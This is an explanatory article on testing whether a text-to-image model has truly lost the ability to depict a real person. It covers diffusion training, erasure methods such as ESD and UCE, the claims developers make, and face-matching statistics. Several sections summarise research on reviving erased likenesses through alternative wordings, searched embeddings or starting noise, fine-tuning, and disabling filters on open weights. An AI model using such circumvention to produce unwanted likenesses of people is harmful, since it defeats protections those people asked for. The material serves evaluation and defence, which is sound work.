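# How to verify that an image model cannot depict a particular real person

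## How an image model learns a person's face and how developers suppress it

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the internet. Those collections include photographs of actors, politicians and other people alongside their names, so a model can often produce a recognisable picture of someone from the name alone. If that person objects, the developer may announce that the model can no longer depict them. Checking that claim requires some knowledge of how the model produces a face and what the developer changed. Below, the *target person* is the real person whose face is at issue, and a *likeness* is an image in which that person is recognisable.

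### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on this subject concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves). Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a full-size picture. The model works entirely on latents because that takes far less computation than working on pixels.

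When a user types a prompt, a text encoder converts its words into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. The program then generates the *starting noise*, an array of random numbers the size of a latent. A neural network, the U-Net, takes in the noise and the embeddings and predicts how much of each number in the array is noise. The program removes part of the predicted noise and repeats both steps on the result until a clean latent remains, which the decoder turns into a picture. Systems in 2021 did this 25 to 1,000 times per image. DDIM, a common sampling procedure, adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same model, prompt and starting noise always produce the same image (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, *TINA+*, 2026).

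The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. At each step, the U-Net computes a "query" from every region of the unfinished image, and a "key" and a "value" from every embedding in the prompt. The better a region's query matches an embedding's key, the more of that embedding's value goes into the region. For an embedding $c$, the key is $W_K c$ and the value is $W_V c$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices. Several suppression methods alter only these matrices.

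Training teaches the U-Net to predict noise by adding noise to real images and scoring its guesses. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent of a training image, $c$ is the embedding of its caption, and $\epsilon$ is an array of random noise. The step $t$ sets how much noise the program mixes into the latent to produce $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The fixed coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so $z_t$ is nearly pure noise when $t$ is large. The U-Net, with weights $\theta$, produces $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, its estimate of the noise. The double bars give the squared distance between the true noise and this estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise and steps.

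One more formula matters for what follows. Training also includes examples with a blank caption, written $\varnothing$, so the network can predict noise with or without a prompt. During generation the program compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

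This is classifier-free guidance. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and $\alpha$ makes the push stronger.

Newer "flow-matching" models, such as FLUX from Black Forest Labs, mix image and noise along a straight line, $z_s = (1-s)z_0 + s\epsilon$. They use a Transformer instead of the U-Net to predict a velocity, the direction and speed of travel between image and noise. The difference between predictions with and without a prompt exists in these models too, as *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so most of what follows has a counterpart in them.

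### How a name becomes tied to a face

A network predicts the noise added to a photograph more accurately if its weights hold information about what the photograph probably shows, and a person's name in the caption is a strong clue. Training on many photographs captioned with the same name therefore adjusts the weights so that the name's embedding moves the image towards that person's face, even though the training loss has no term for faces or names.

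*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) examines how many photographs a model needs to learn a person's face. It defines the "imitation threshold" as the number of training images of a person at which a model begins to produce recognisable pictures of them. Measuring the threshold directly would mean training the same model repeatedly with different numbers of photographs of one person, which the researchers estimate would cost about $10 million. They instead compared how existing models depict different people, using 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some absent from the training data and some present in many thousands of images. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and one earlier latent diffusion model.

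Verma and colleagues could not count a person's training photographs from captions alone, because on average only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or artist in the study showed that person or that artist's work. So they checked each image automatically against up to ten reference pictures. They then generated 1,000 images per person from five plain prompts containing the name, and scored how similar the generated faces were to the person's closest training photographs. They ordered people by number of photographs and used a standard statistical procedure to find the count at which the scores jump.

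For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the jump came at 371 images for celebrities and 302 for politicians. Across the four models, the estimates for faces ranged from 284 to 626 (the paper's range of 200 to 700 also covers artistic styles). Politicians probably need fewer images because about twice as many of their photographs show them alone, which makes it easier for the model to link the name to the right face.

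These numbers are less certain than they look. When Verma and colleagues repeated the estimate on 1,000 random subsets of people, the celebrity figure for Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 399 plus or minus 85. They also asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below. The ratings correlated well with the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.85), but the threshold and the raters agreed on whether the model could imitate a celebrity only 82.5% of the time. A more direct test supports the order of magnitude. When they trained an existing model further on people who were not in its training data, it needed about 250 images of each.

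Counting the images under a person's name does not always predict whether the model can imitate them. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, well below the threshold, but the model imitated her fairly well. She had also worked as Thandie Newton, and another 12,177 images used that spelling. The two spellings have nearly identical embeddings, so the images under the second also taught the model to depict her under the first. Cacee Cobb was an exception in the other direction. She had 706 images but a low score, and only six of the images showed her alone.

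The threshold also describes a group of people rather than any individual, and the method assumes that every photograph contributes equally. Verma and colleagues caution that the threshold may not apply to larger models or models that are trained further. They tested only prompts containing the person's name. A developer who can show that the training data held only fifty photographs of someone, counting every spelling of the name, has given good reason to expect that prompting with the name will not produce the person's face. Somebody still has to test the model to find out whether that is true for this particular person.

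### Where a developer can intervene

*Suppression* covers any measure meant to stop a model or service producing a likeness. The earliest and most thorough measure is to leave the person out of the training data. If the estimates above are roughly right, the removal need not be perfect, since a few dozen overlooked photographs would usually be too few for the model to learn the face. Removing someone later this way means retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, the filtered model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, against 796 for the unfiltered version 1.4. Nudity is a far more diffuse category than one person's face, so these results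 are only a limited guide to how well filtering would remove a person. Most people who want their likeness removed will ask after the model exists, and few developers would retrain a large model for each of them.

Other measures leave the weights unchanged. A developer can reverse the guidance formula so that each step moves the image away from the target person's name. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method from the early 2020s, does this with a list of unsafe concepts. The developer can also filter, either by refusing prompts that contain the name or by withholding finished images in which a classifier recognizes the person's face. Live services rely on such filters.

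Steering and filtering are both extra code wrapped around the model, so someone who has the code and the weights can remove them. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter against explicit images, but users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. The value of a measure therefore depends on what access a user or tester has. *Black-box* access means only being able to send inputs and look at outputs, as the customer of an online service does, while *white-box* access means having the weights themselves. Some white-box testers can inspect the weights but not change them, as Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) assumed in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Others can retrain the model and even compare it with the original, unsuppressed version, as in the experiments of Tae and colleagues. A filter on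 a company's server may work well against black-box users, but it offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the model.

### Changing the weights

*Erasure* is suppression by changing a model's weights after training, which produces an *erased model*. The change is useful because it is stored in the model file, so every copy includes it. Gandikota and colleagues proposed one of the first methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which is still a common baseline for comparison, although many other methods have followed.

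ESD starts from a statement of what the erased model should do:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, produces an image $x$, and $P_\theta(x)$ is the same probability for the erased model. $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ depicts $c$, here the target person. Dividing by it makes an image less likely the more it resembles that person, and the exponent $\eta$ sets how strong this effect is.

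Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible image. But a diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the slope of the logarithm of such a probability, which shows how to change an image to make it more likely. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule turns the statement about probabilities into one about predictions:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,]$$

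The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with a minus sign. Suppose that for one number in the array, the original model predicts 0.2 with a blank prompt and 0.5 with the person's name, so the name adds 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, ESD trains the new model to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when given the name, which is as far below the blank-prompt value as the original prediction was above it. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as remapping the concept to a blank prompt. This description is exact when $\eta = 0$, but any positive value trains the model to move past the blank-prompt prediction, away from the concept.

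The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. The second copy begins generating an image from the name and stops partway. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that half-finished image twice, once with the name and once without, and the program combines the two predictions as above. It then adjusts the second copy to bring its prediction for the name closer to the combined one. The procedure needs only the person's name, not photographs, because the original model supplies all the information about the face.

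The left-hand side of the formula constrains only the prediction that the model makes when the prompt contains $c$, so a model can meet this objective while its weights still hold a good deal of information about the face. How far the effect spreads depends on which weights the developer lets change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. When Gandikota and colleagues applied it to Van Gogh, his style disappeared from prompts that named him, and other artists' styles stayed nearly intact. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and acts whether or not the prompt mentions the concept, but it also removed traces of Van Gogh from the work of other painters. ESD-x seems the natural choice for a single face because it does the least harm to everyone else, although its effect is also the most closely tied to the person's name. Pham and colleagues used it to erase two film actors.

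Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not get around their method, ESD, even if they had the model's weights. Within months, Pham and colleagues showed that erased likenesses can return. Developers have nonetheless adapted ESD to newer models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow matching that applies the same formula to velocities and adds a term to reduce attention to the words in the person's name.

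Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is one of three later methods that recur in the tests. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. UCE involves no training and takes less than a minute. It solves directly for new matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that give the unwanted name the keys and values of some other phrase while disturbing a chosen list of other names as little as possible. In tests on artists' names, it could erase about 100 at once before image quality fell.

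*MACE* (2024) is also designed to remove long lists of concepts, and its examples include a celebrity, Bill Clinton. It trains a small add-on to the weights for each concept, then merges all the add-ons in one calculation. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE can handle up to 100 concepts, but that it takes a lot of computation and does not work on autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

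STEREO is designed to stop erased concepts from coming back. It first searches for inputs that still revive the concept, then uses them during erasure so that the defence covers more than the plain name. According to *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, STEREO withstands a search for embeddings that revive the concept, but it reduces image quality somewhat.

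## What "cannot depict" can mean

A developer who says that a model cannot depict someone may mean any of five things. Anyone relying on the statement needs to know which, because evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

| Claim | What it states | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name claim | Prompts naming the target person no longer produce the likeness | Prompts with the name that show the person more often than chance would |
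| Text claim | No text prompt produces the likeness | A nickname, a film role or any other wording that does |
| Input claim | No embedding, starting noise or partial image produces the likeness | One such input that does |
| Retraining claim | Further training restores the likeness no more easily than it would teach the model a stranger's face | A likeness that returns after less training than a stranger's face needs |
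| Photo claim | The model or service will not depict the person even when given a photograph of them | A new picture of the person based on an uploaded photograph |

The name claim matters most to well-known people whose complaint is about casual users of an online service, many of whom will probably give up if typing the name fails. Someone targeted by a determined harasser needs the text claim, because the harasser can try hundreds of wordings. A public release of the weights calls for the input claim, because anyone who downloads them can bypass the text encoder and feed any numbers into the network. It also calls for the retraining claim, because downloaders can train the model further.

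Any model with public weights can learn a new face from enough photographs, so a developer can only promise that the erased model learns the target person's face no more easily than a stranger's. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses a related idea, "erasure persistence", for whether suppression survives fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small set of data). Suppression that fails this test counts against the retraining claim only if the same training would have taught the model a stranger's face less well.

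The photo claim matters most to private individuals. A model needs hundreds of photographs to learn a face during its original training, but an image-editing service may need only one uploaded photo. For someone with thirty pictures online, this may be the only useful claim of the five.

### Which claims imply which

The text claim implies the name claim, because prompts containing the name are text prompts. The input claim implies the text claim, because every prompt reaches the network as embeddings. The reverse implications don't hold. Blocking a name leaves other wordings available, and text prompts can produce only a small fraction of the possible embeddings because they draw on a fixed vocabulary. These implications hold only when both claims are about the same system. A filter can make the text claim true of a service even if it is false of the underlying model.

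The retraining claim nearly implies the name claim, because a model that already draws the person from the name needs no further training to do so, while a stranger's face would require some. The retraining claim and the input claim do not imply each other. If a tester can find an embedding that produces a stranger's face, finding one for the target person does not show that the model learned anything about that person in particular. Conversely, a developer could set a few essential weights to zero so that no input yields the face, yet leave almost everything the model learned about it in place. A short run of training might then make the model able to produce the face again.

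The photo claim is largely independent of the other four. A model can satisfy all of those and still copy a face from an uploaded photograph. Refusing all uploads doesn't settle the other claims either, since the service may still draw a celebrity when given their name. The photo claim overlaps with the input claim when the "partial image" is a photograph of the person with an area blanked out. If the visible part identifies them, the test is more a test of the photo claim than of the input claim.

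### Avoidance and removal

The usual evidence for the name claim is that a tester types the name and somebody else appears. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In "guidance-based avoidance", the erased model still holds the concept but steers away from it. In "destruction-based removal", the concept itself becomes unlikely, so the model produces something similar even when the prompt still pushes it towards the concept.

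Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer:

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the model produces image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ measures how well $x$ fits the prompt $c$. Roughly, avoidance changes $P(c \mid x)$, while removal lowers $P(x)$ for every image that shows the target person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of a model's unprompted images shows the target person, and that prompting with the name raises this to nine in ten. The name has multiplied the odds by about nine million. An avoidance method that cancels this effect brings the rate back to one in a million, but any other input with the same effect would still raise it to nine in ten. A removal method might leave the name's effect alone and cut the unprompted rate to one in a trillion, so that prompting with the name produces the person about nine times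 in a million. A tester who generates 1,000 images from the name will almost certainly see no likeness from either model, even though a different input could make the first model produce the person nearly every time.

A normal-looking picture also proves little because, as Lu and colleagues note, a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters. The output of a model that never learned a person's likeness therefore looks like that of a model that learned it but avoids producing it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal article about copyright, similarly argues that memorised training images remain in the model even if a prompt that can reproduce them does not do so every time.

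Lu and colleagues probed seven erasure methods in several ways. ESD and UCE behaved like avoidance, while gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at the target concept, came closest to removal. STEREO resisted some probes but not others. The methods closer to removal also damaged unrelated concepts more. It is reasonable to assume that faces follow the same pattern, but these experiments covered only ten kinds of object and three art styles.

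### Hard cases

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear what an ideal erasure should do. They ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's. With faces, the question might be whether erasing a person should also remove a sibling who looks similar.

Suppose a model draws faces well but was trained without any pictures of the target person. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, generated pictures of people with very few training images scored close to 0 for similarity to the real person, while those of the most photographed people reached about 0.5. The name claim therefore holds for this model, and so does the retraining claim, since the person was not in its training data. But a long search might still find an embedding or starting noise that produces the person's face, so the input claim, taken literally, can be false.

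A model may also produce the face by chance, with no name in the prompt. If a face-matching program wrongly accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people, 1,000 pictures of random faces will contain, on average, about one apparent match with the target person. One match is therefore weak evidence that the model can depict the person. The tester also needs to run the same test on a *negative control*, a model known to have been trained without any data about the person, and compare the two match rates.

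If a prompt names a known lookalike, the model produces a picture of the lookalike, and a test that counts it as the target person has recorded a *false match*. But if the target person's own name produces the lookalike, users will take the picture for the target person, so it should count against the name claim. This could well happen after removal, which Lu and colleagues describe as pushing the model to a nearby concept. For a face, the nearest concept may be a very similar face.

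A recognisable caricature is a likeness, even if a face-matching program fails to match it to the person. Tests often leave out drawings. Verma and colleagues, for instance, used only prompts for close-ups, headshots and portraits. That suited their purpose, but it would not test a developer's name claim for cartoons.

A detailed verbal description of the face is harder to classify than an indirect name such as "the actor who played" a certain role. The indirect name works only if the model has connected the role to the face, whereas a description of someone's jaw, eyebrows and hairline carries information about the face itself. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains why no erasure can fully prevent such reconstruction, using the example of a language model from which the developer has perfectly removed the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts "cat",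 "big" and "striped", and it needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can therefore restore the concept by defining a tiger as a big striped cat. Similarly, a face consists of features that an image model needs for drawing other people. Strictly, a description that produces a recognisable picture refutes the text claim. But if the description works equally well on the negative control, the face came from the user's description and not from a failure of the erasure.

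For a private person who shares a name with a celebrity, the name claim holds with or without erasure, because the prompt brings up the celebrity. Erasing the name would not affect whether the model can depict the private person's face, and a developer who counted captions would wrongly attribute thousands of the celebrity's photographs to the private person. The private person would do better to ask for the photo claim, or for the text claim with tests that add their town or occupation to the name.

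### The any-face argument

The model that never saw the person suggests a general argument that no capable image model can entirely lose a face:

1. A general image model can produce almost any human face, including faces absent from its training data.
2. The target person's face is one of these, and it has close neighbours that nobody has asked the developer to remove.
3. So some input produces the target person's face, whether or not the model learned it from photographs.
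4. The developer could prevent this only by removing the neighbouring faces as well, which would spoil the model for drawing other people.
5. "Cannot depict" therefore cannot mean that the image is out of the model's reach. It can only mean that users cannot direct the model to it.

The first premise is plausible, but nobody has established it for every face. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross, 2023) estimates how many distinct people a face generator can produce. The estimate divides the area that all the generated faces cover in a face-recognition program's embedding space by the area that one person's pictures would cover. For the generator StyleGAN3, the upper bound was 1.43 million people when the program wrongly accepts 0.1% of comparisons, and about 18,000 when it wrongly accepts 1%. For DCFace, another generator, the upper bound was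 about 11,900 at the 0.1% rate.

The premise can still hold even though these numbers are tiny beside the world's population, because at such tolerances each "person" in the count represents many real people. The estimate does not show whether a given real face falls within the generator's range, which is what matters here. Most of the faces appeared to be between 20 and 40 years old, so a small child or a very old person might well fall outside that range. These were also specialised face generators, and a general text-to-image model could have a wider or narrower range.

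The third step has some experimental support. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) found starting noise that led models to closely reproduce given pictures of concepts erased from them, such as churches and parachutes. They count anything a model can generate as part of its memory, whether it comes from training or from generalisation. The fourth premise rests mostly on intuition. A developer might be able to remove only a very narrow range of faces, but if that range is narrow enough to spare a sibling, the faces just outside it may still be recognisable as the target person.

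The best objection to the test "some input produces it" is that it is far too easy to pass. A program that chose every pixel at random could, in principle, produce any photograph, but nobody would say it can depict anyone. Distinguishing that program from a model that has learned a face requires considering how likely the image is and how much information the user must supply.

Rusanovsky and colleagues say a model has forgotten a concept when it can no longer generate it with "reasonable likelihood". They report that the starting noise they found for erased concepts was about as likely as the noise for ordinary pictures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because starting noise for the model they used, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is an array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers, and nearly every random draw of that many numbers has about the same likelihood. A particular array can be typical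 and still never come up in practice, like one particular order of a shuffled pack of cards.

The array is as large as a finished picture's latent, so a tester who uses a photograph to search for it may be supplying the face rather than recovering it from the model. A name contains almost no information about a face, so if prompting with the name produces the person's likeness, the model must hold the rest. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same difficulty in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, where their audit adds signals from the original model to the erased one. When the concept returns, the erased model may have assembled it from those signals.

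Users may not need much information. Picking one face out of 1.43 million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A good description might contain that much, at least if a loose match is enough. The objection therefore qualifies the argument's conclusion but does not restore an absolute "cannot". With enough effort, users can direct a general model to almost anyone. A developer can still meaningfully claim that directing it to the target person takes as much effort and information as directing it to a stranger.

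### The never-trained standard

Machine unlearning, the study of how to remove training data from a finished model, has a different standard of success: the model should behave as if its developer had never used the data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) states this formally. For a removed item $x$ and every possible resulting model $h$, the requirement amounts to

$$e^{-\tau} \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{removing } x \text{ yields } h)}{P(\text{training without } x \text{ yields } h)} \;\le\; e^{\tau}$$

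where $\tau$ is a small number, so that the ratio stays close to one. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different models. It says nothing about what any picture looks like.

Retraining from scratch without the data meets this standard by construction, but it does not guarantee that the likeness is absent. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on Creative Commons pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. Photographs of a person raise the same problem. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover only pictures of the person alone, or also family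 photographs and photographs with the person in the background. A developer who deletes only the solo portraits can fully meet the standard for those portraits and still have a model that learned the face from the other photographs. Even if the developer finds and deletes every photograph, a user can still supply a new one.

The absence of the likeness does not show that the standard has been met, either. A person well below the imitation threshold will probably never appear when prompted by name, even though the developer trained on their photographs. Filters can even make the two goals conflict because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, an operator may have to keep information about a person to recognise and block it.

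If a model never saw the person in any form, it automatically satisfies one of the five claims, the retraining claim, because the person is a stranger to it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) relies on this difference between retraining and unlearning, since harmless further training should not bring deleted content back in a model retrained without it, but often does in a model that has only been through unlearning. The reverse does not hold, because a model may treat someone as a stranger while their photographs still influence how it draws hats or lighting. A person who objects that a company used their pictures without consent therefore needs the never-trained standard, and clean test images do not answer that complaint. Proof that the company deleted their photographs is not enough for someone who fears fake pictures, who needs one or more of the five claims.

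## Deciding whether an image shows the person

Every test of whether a model can depict someone ends with a set of images, and a judge, normally a program, decides which of them show the target person. The usual result is a *recovery rate*, the share of test images that the judge counts as likenesses (many papers call it the attack success rate). Because the judge makes mistakes, the recovery rate can be above zero for a model that never produces the person, or zero for one that often does.

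### Classifiers with a fixed list of names

Much of the research on erasing celebrities uses the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to decide whether an image shows the person. GIPHY (2019), an online library of short animated pictures, built the detector to label its own collection and reported 98% accuracy across more than 2,300 celebrities. The detector is a neural network that finds and identifies the faces in a picture, according to NVIDIA's *GIPHY Releases an Open Source AI Celebrity Detector*. For each face, it returns names from its list, ranked by confidence.

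Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turn these rankings into a recovery rate for an erased celebrity $c$:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x_i)=c\}$$

$N$ is the number of images and $\hat y(x_i)$ is the top-ranked name for image $x_i$. The term after the sum is 1 if that name is $c$ and 0 otherwise. After Bill Clinton was erased from the model, his name ranked first for two of 150 images (1.33%).

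Only the classifier's top name counts, so a picture in which the target person comes a close second scores the same as a picture of a stranger. This can mislead. After Shi and colleagues erased the alpine sea holly from a model, the model still generated flowers that looked much like it, but a classifier labelled them as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. A generated face could likewise be given a lookalike's name and still be recognisable to everyone who knows the target person.

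The detector cannot identify anyone who is not on its list, including private people and anyone who became famous after GIPHY assembled the list. Their recovery rate will be 0% on every model, even one trained on their photographs.

The detector can fail to recognise even people on its list. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to generated videos of five public figures, including Barack Obama and Taylor Swift. Before any erasure, its average score for the right person was 63.4% on one video model and 67.1% on another. The models may have drawn some faces badly, or the detector may have missed good likenesses, and the scores cannot show which. After erasure, the second model's score was 19.2%, more than a quarter of its score before erasure. A tester therefore needs a *positive control*, the same test on a model known to produce the person, as well as a negative control.

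A detector can also report a match in an image that doesn't show the person. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried seven ways to make the model depict her again. In three of the seven tests, the detector matched eight images in total to Swift, giving recovery rates of 4%, 4% and 8%. The researchers inspected the eight images and concluded that none showed a recognisable Swift, but they left the rates uncorrected in their results. A fourth test, which searched for starting noise instead of a prompt, gave a rate of 6%, and they did not attribute this to detector errors.

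The way VisualErase works may help explain the false matches. It trains the model on 50 pairs of pictures, each a picture of Swift and an edited copy that shows a different young woman with the same pose, expression and hairstyle. A model that has learned this substitution will tend to draw women who share much of Swift's appearance, and her name may well be the closest match among the 2,300 on the list.

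The opposite error, where the detector misses a likeness, is harder to rule out because Xiang and colleagues also used the detector to screen the replacement faces. They made 300 candidates, and Swift was not among the detector's top 20 names for any of them. In effect, they trained the model towards faces that this detector does not identify as Taylor Swift. If the detector misses some faces that people would recognise as hers, the erased model could produce those faces and still score 0%. A judge that was not used in training would give stronger evidence, and the images that the detector did not flag deserve the same inspection as the eight it did.

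### Images with no face in them

An image without a face counts as "not recognised", so a method can lower its recovery rate by making the model stop drawing faces. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They erased one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, generated 250 images of the erased people in each setting, and counted how many images the GIPHY detector found a face in.

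With ESD, the method that steers predictions away from the name, only 66.0% to 73.6% of the images contained a face. AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to withstand prompts designed to revive the erased concept, produced a face in 70.8% of images when it erased one celebrity and 82.8% when it erased five. UCE and GLoCE, which adds a small module to the model for each erased person, both stayed above 98%. TEA, which retrains only the text encoder, never fell below 96.8%. The recovery rates for ESD and AdvUnlearn were therefore low partly because some of their images contained no face to recognise.

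Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a person's name produces an empty chair, users who type the name do not get the likeness, and the name claim holds for that prompt. But the picture is poor evidence that the model has lost the face. Let $f$ be the share of images with a face and $q$ the recovery rate among those images. The overall recovery rate is then

$$r = f \times q$$

Suppose two models each produce 20 recognised images out of 1,000. If the first drew a face in every image, its $q$ is 2%. If the second drew a face in only 200 images, its $q$ is 10%, and a prompt that reliably produced faces might raise its overall rate, $r$, to about 10%. Reporting $f$ next to $r$ lets readers see this difference.

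A face detector can also miss a face, especially if it is small, turned away or painted. Someone should look through a sample of the images where the detector found no face before counting them as faceless.

### Similarity to reference photographs

To score a person who is on nobody's list, a tester can compare each generated face with photographs of them. Face-recognition networks such as ArcFace convert a face into an embedding. Their training pushes photographs of the same person towards embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

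$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the embedding of the generated face and $b$ is the embedding of a reference photograph. The score $s$ is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The tester picks a threshold $\tau$ and counts the image as a match if $s \ge \tau$.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publicly evaluates face-recognition programs, distinguishes two kinds of error. A false match, or false positive, happens when two people's faces are similar once digitised. A miss, or false negative, happens when two pictures of one person get too low a similarity score because the person's appearance or the image's properties have changed.

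To set the threshold, a tester scores many pairs of photographs of different people and picks the value that only a tolerable share of the pairs reach. With a million pairs and a tolerance of one in 1,000, the threshold is the 1,000th highest score. The tester then scores pairs of photographs of the same person to find how many true matches fall below the threshold. As the threshold rises, false matches fall towards zero and misses rise towards 100%, a trade-off that NIST (2019) plotted for the algorithms it tested.

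Current programs miss few true matches and make few false ones when the inputs are ordinary photographs. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches in a test on border photographs, with a false-match rate of one in a million. That result ranked only 112th among the more than 350 algorithms evaluated.

There is little evidence about how well these thresholds carry over to generated faces. Verma and colleagues' experiments suggest that they may not, since even the most photographed people reached average similarities of only about 0.5. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, obtained even lower scores for video. They generated clips of Angela Merkel, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Queen Elizabeth II with three video models, using 30 prompts per person, and compared the faces with real ones using ArcFace.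 The models' average similarities ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 before erasure and from 0.09 to 0.17 after it.

The average score clearly drops, but it does not show how many clips are still recognisable. Suppose one clip in ten scores 0.6 and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.105, which looks like a successful erasure even though a tenth of the clips may be good likenesses. Averages are also hard to compare between people. On the model HunyuanVideo, Biden scored 0.30 after Ye and colleagues had erased him, while Merkel scored only 0.27 before they had erased her. Any threshold low enough to count the average Merkel clip as a likeness would also count the average erased Biden clip. The share of clips above a threshold would be more useful, with the threshold checked against clips that people agree show the person.

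### Ten recoveries from a model that knows nothing

Suppose a tester has set the threshold for a false-match rate of one in 1,000 and generates 10,000 images, each with one face, from a model that has never seen the target person. The expected number of matches is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10$$

Ten images that seem to show the person are the expected result from a model that cannot depict them, and seven or thirteen would be unremarkable too. A tester without a baseline might easily see those ten images and report that the erasure failed.

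To get a baseline for how many matches occur without the name, the tester generates another 10,000 images from the same model, using prompts that omit the name but ask for the same sort of picture, and scores them the same way. If these prompts produce 10 matches and the prompts with the name produce 11, the name has had no detectable effect. If the prompts with the name produce 40, the baseline accounts for only about 10 of them, and the other 30 or so need another explanation.

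Misses call for a second correction. Let $b$ be the match rate on the baseline, $h$ the share of true likenesses that the judge catches, and $r_{\text{obs}}$ the observed match rate. The estimated true rate is

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} - b}{h - b}$$

With 40 matches in 10,000 images, $r_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.004. With $b$ at 0.001 and a judge that catches 60% of true likenesses, $r$ is 0.003 / 0.599, or about 0.5%. The best estimate is then about 50 likenesses, more than the 40 reported. The tester should measure $h$ on images that people agree show the person, so that bad drawings don't count as the judge's misses.

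This arithmetic works only if the baseline resembles the test, an assumption that fails most easily for faces. According to NIST's summary of its 2019 study, most face-recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and the size of the difference depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. An overall false-match rate can therefore be badly wrong for a particular person.

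NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a formula for searches of a database containing several groups, and it carries over to generated images:

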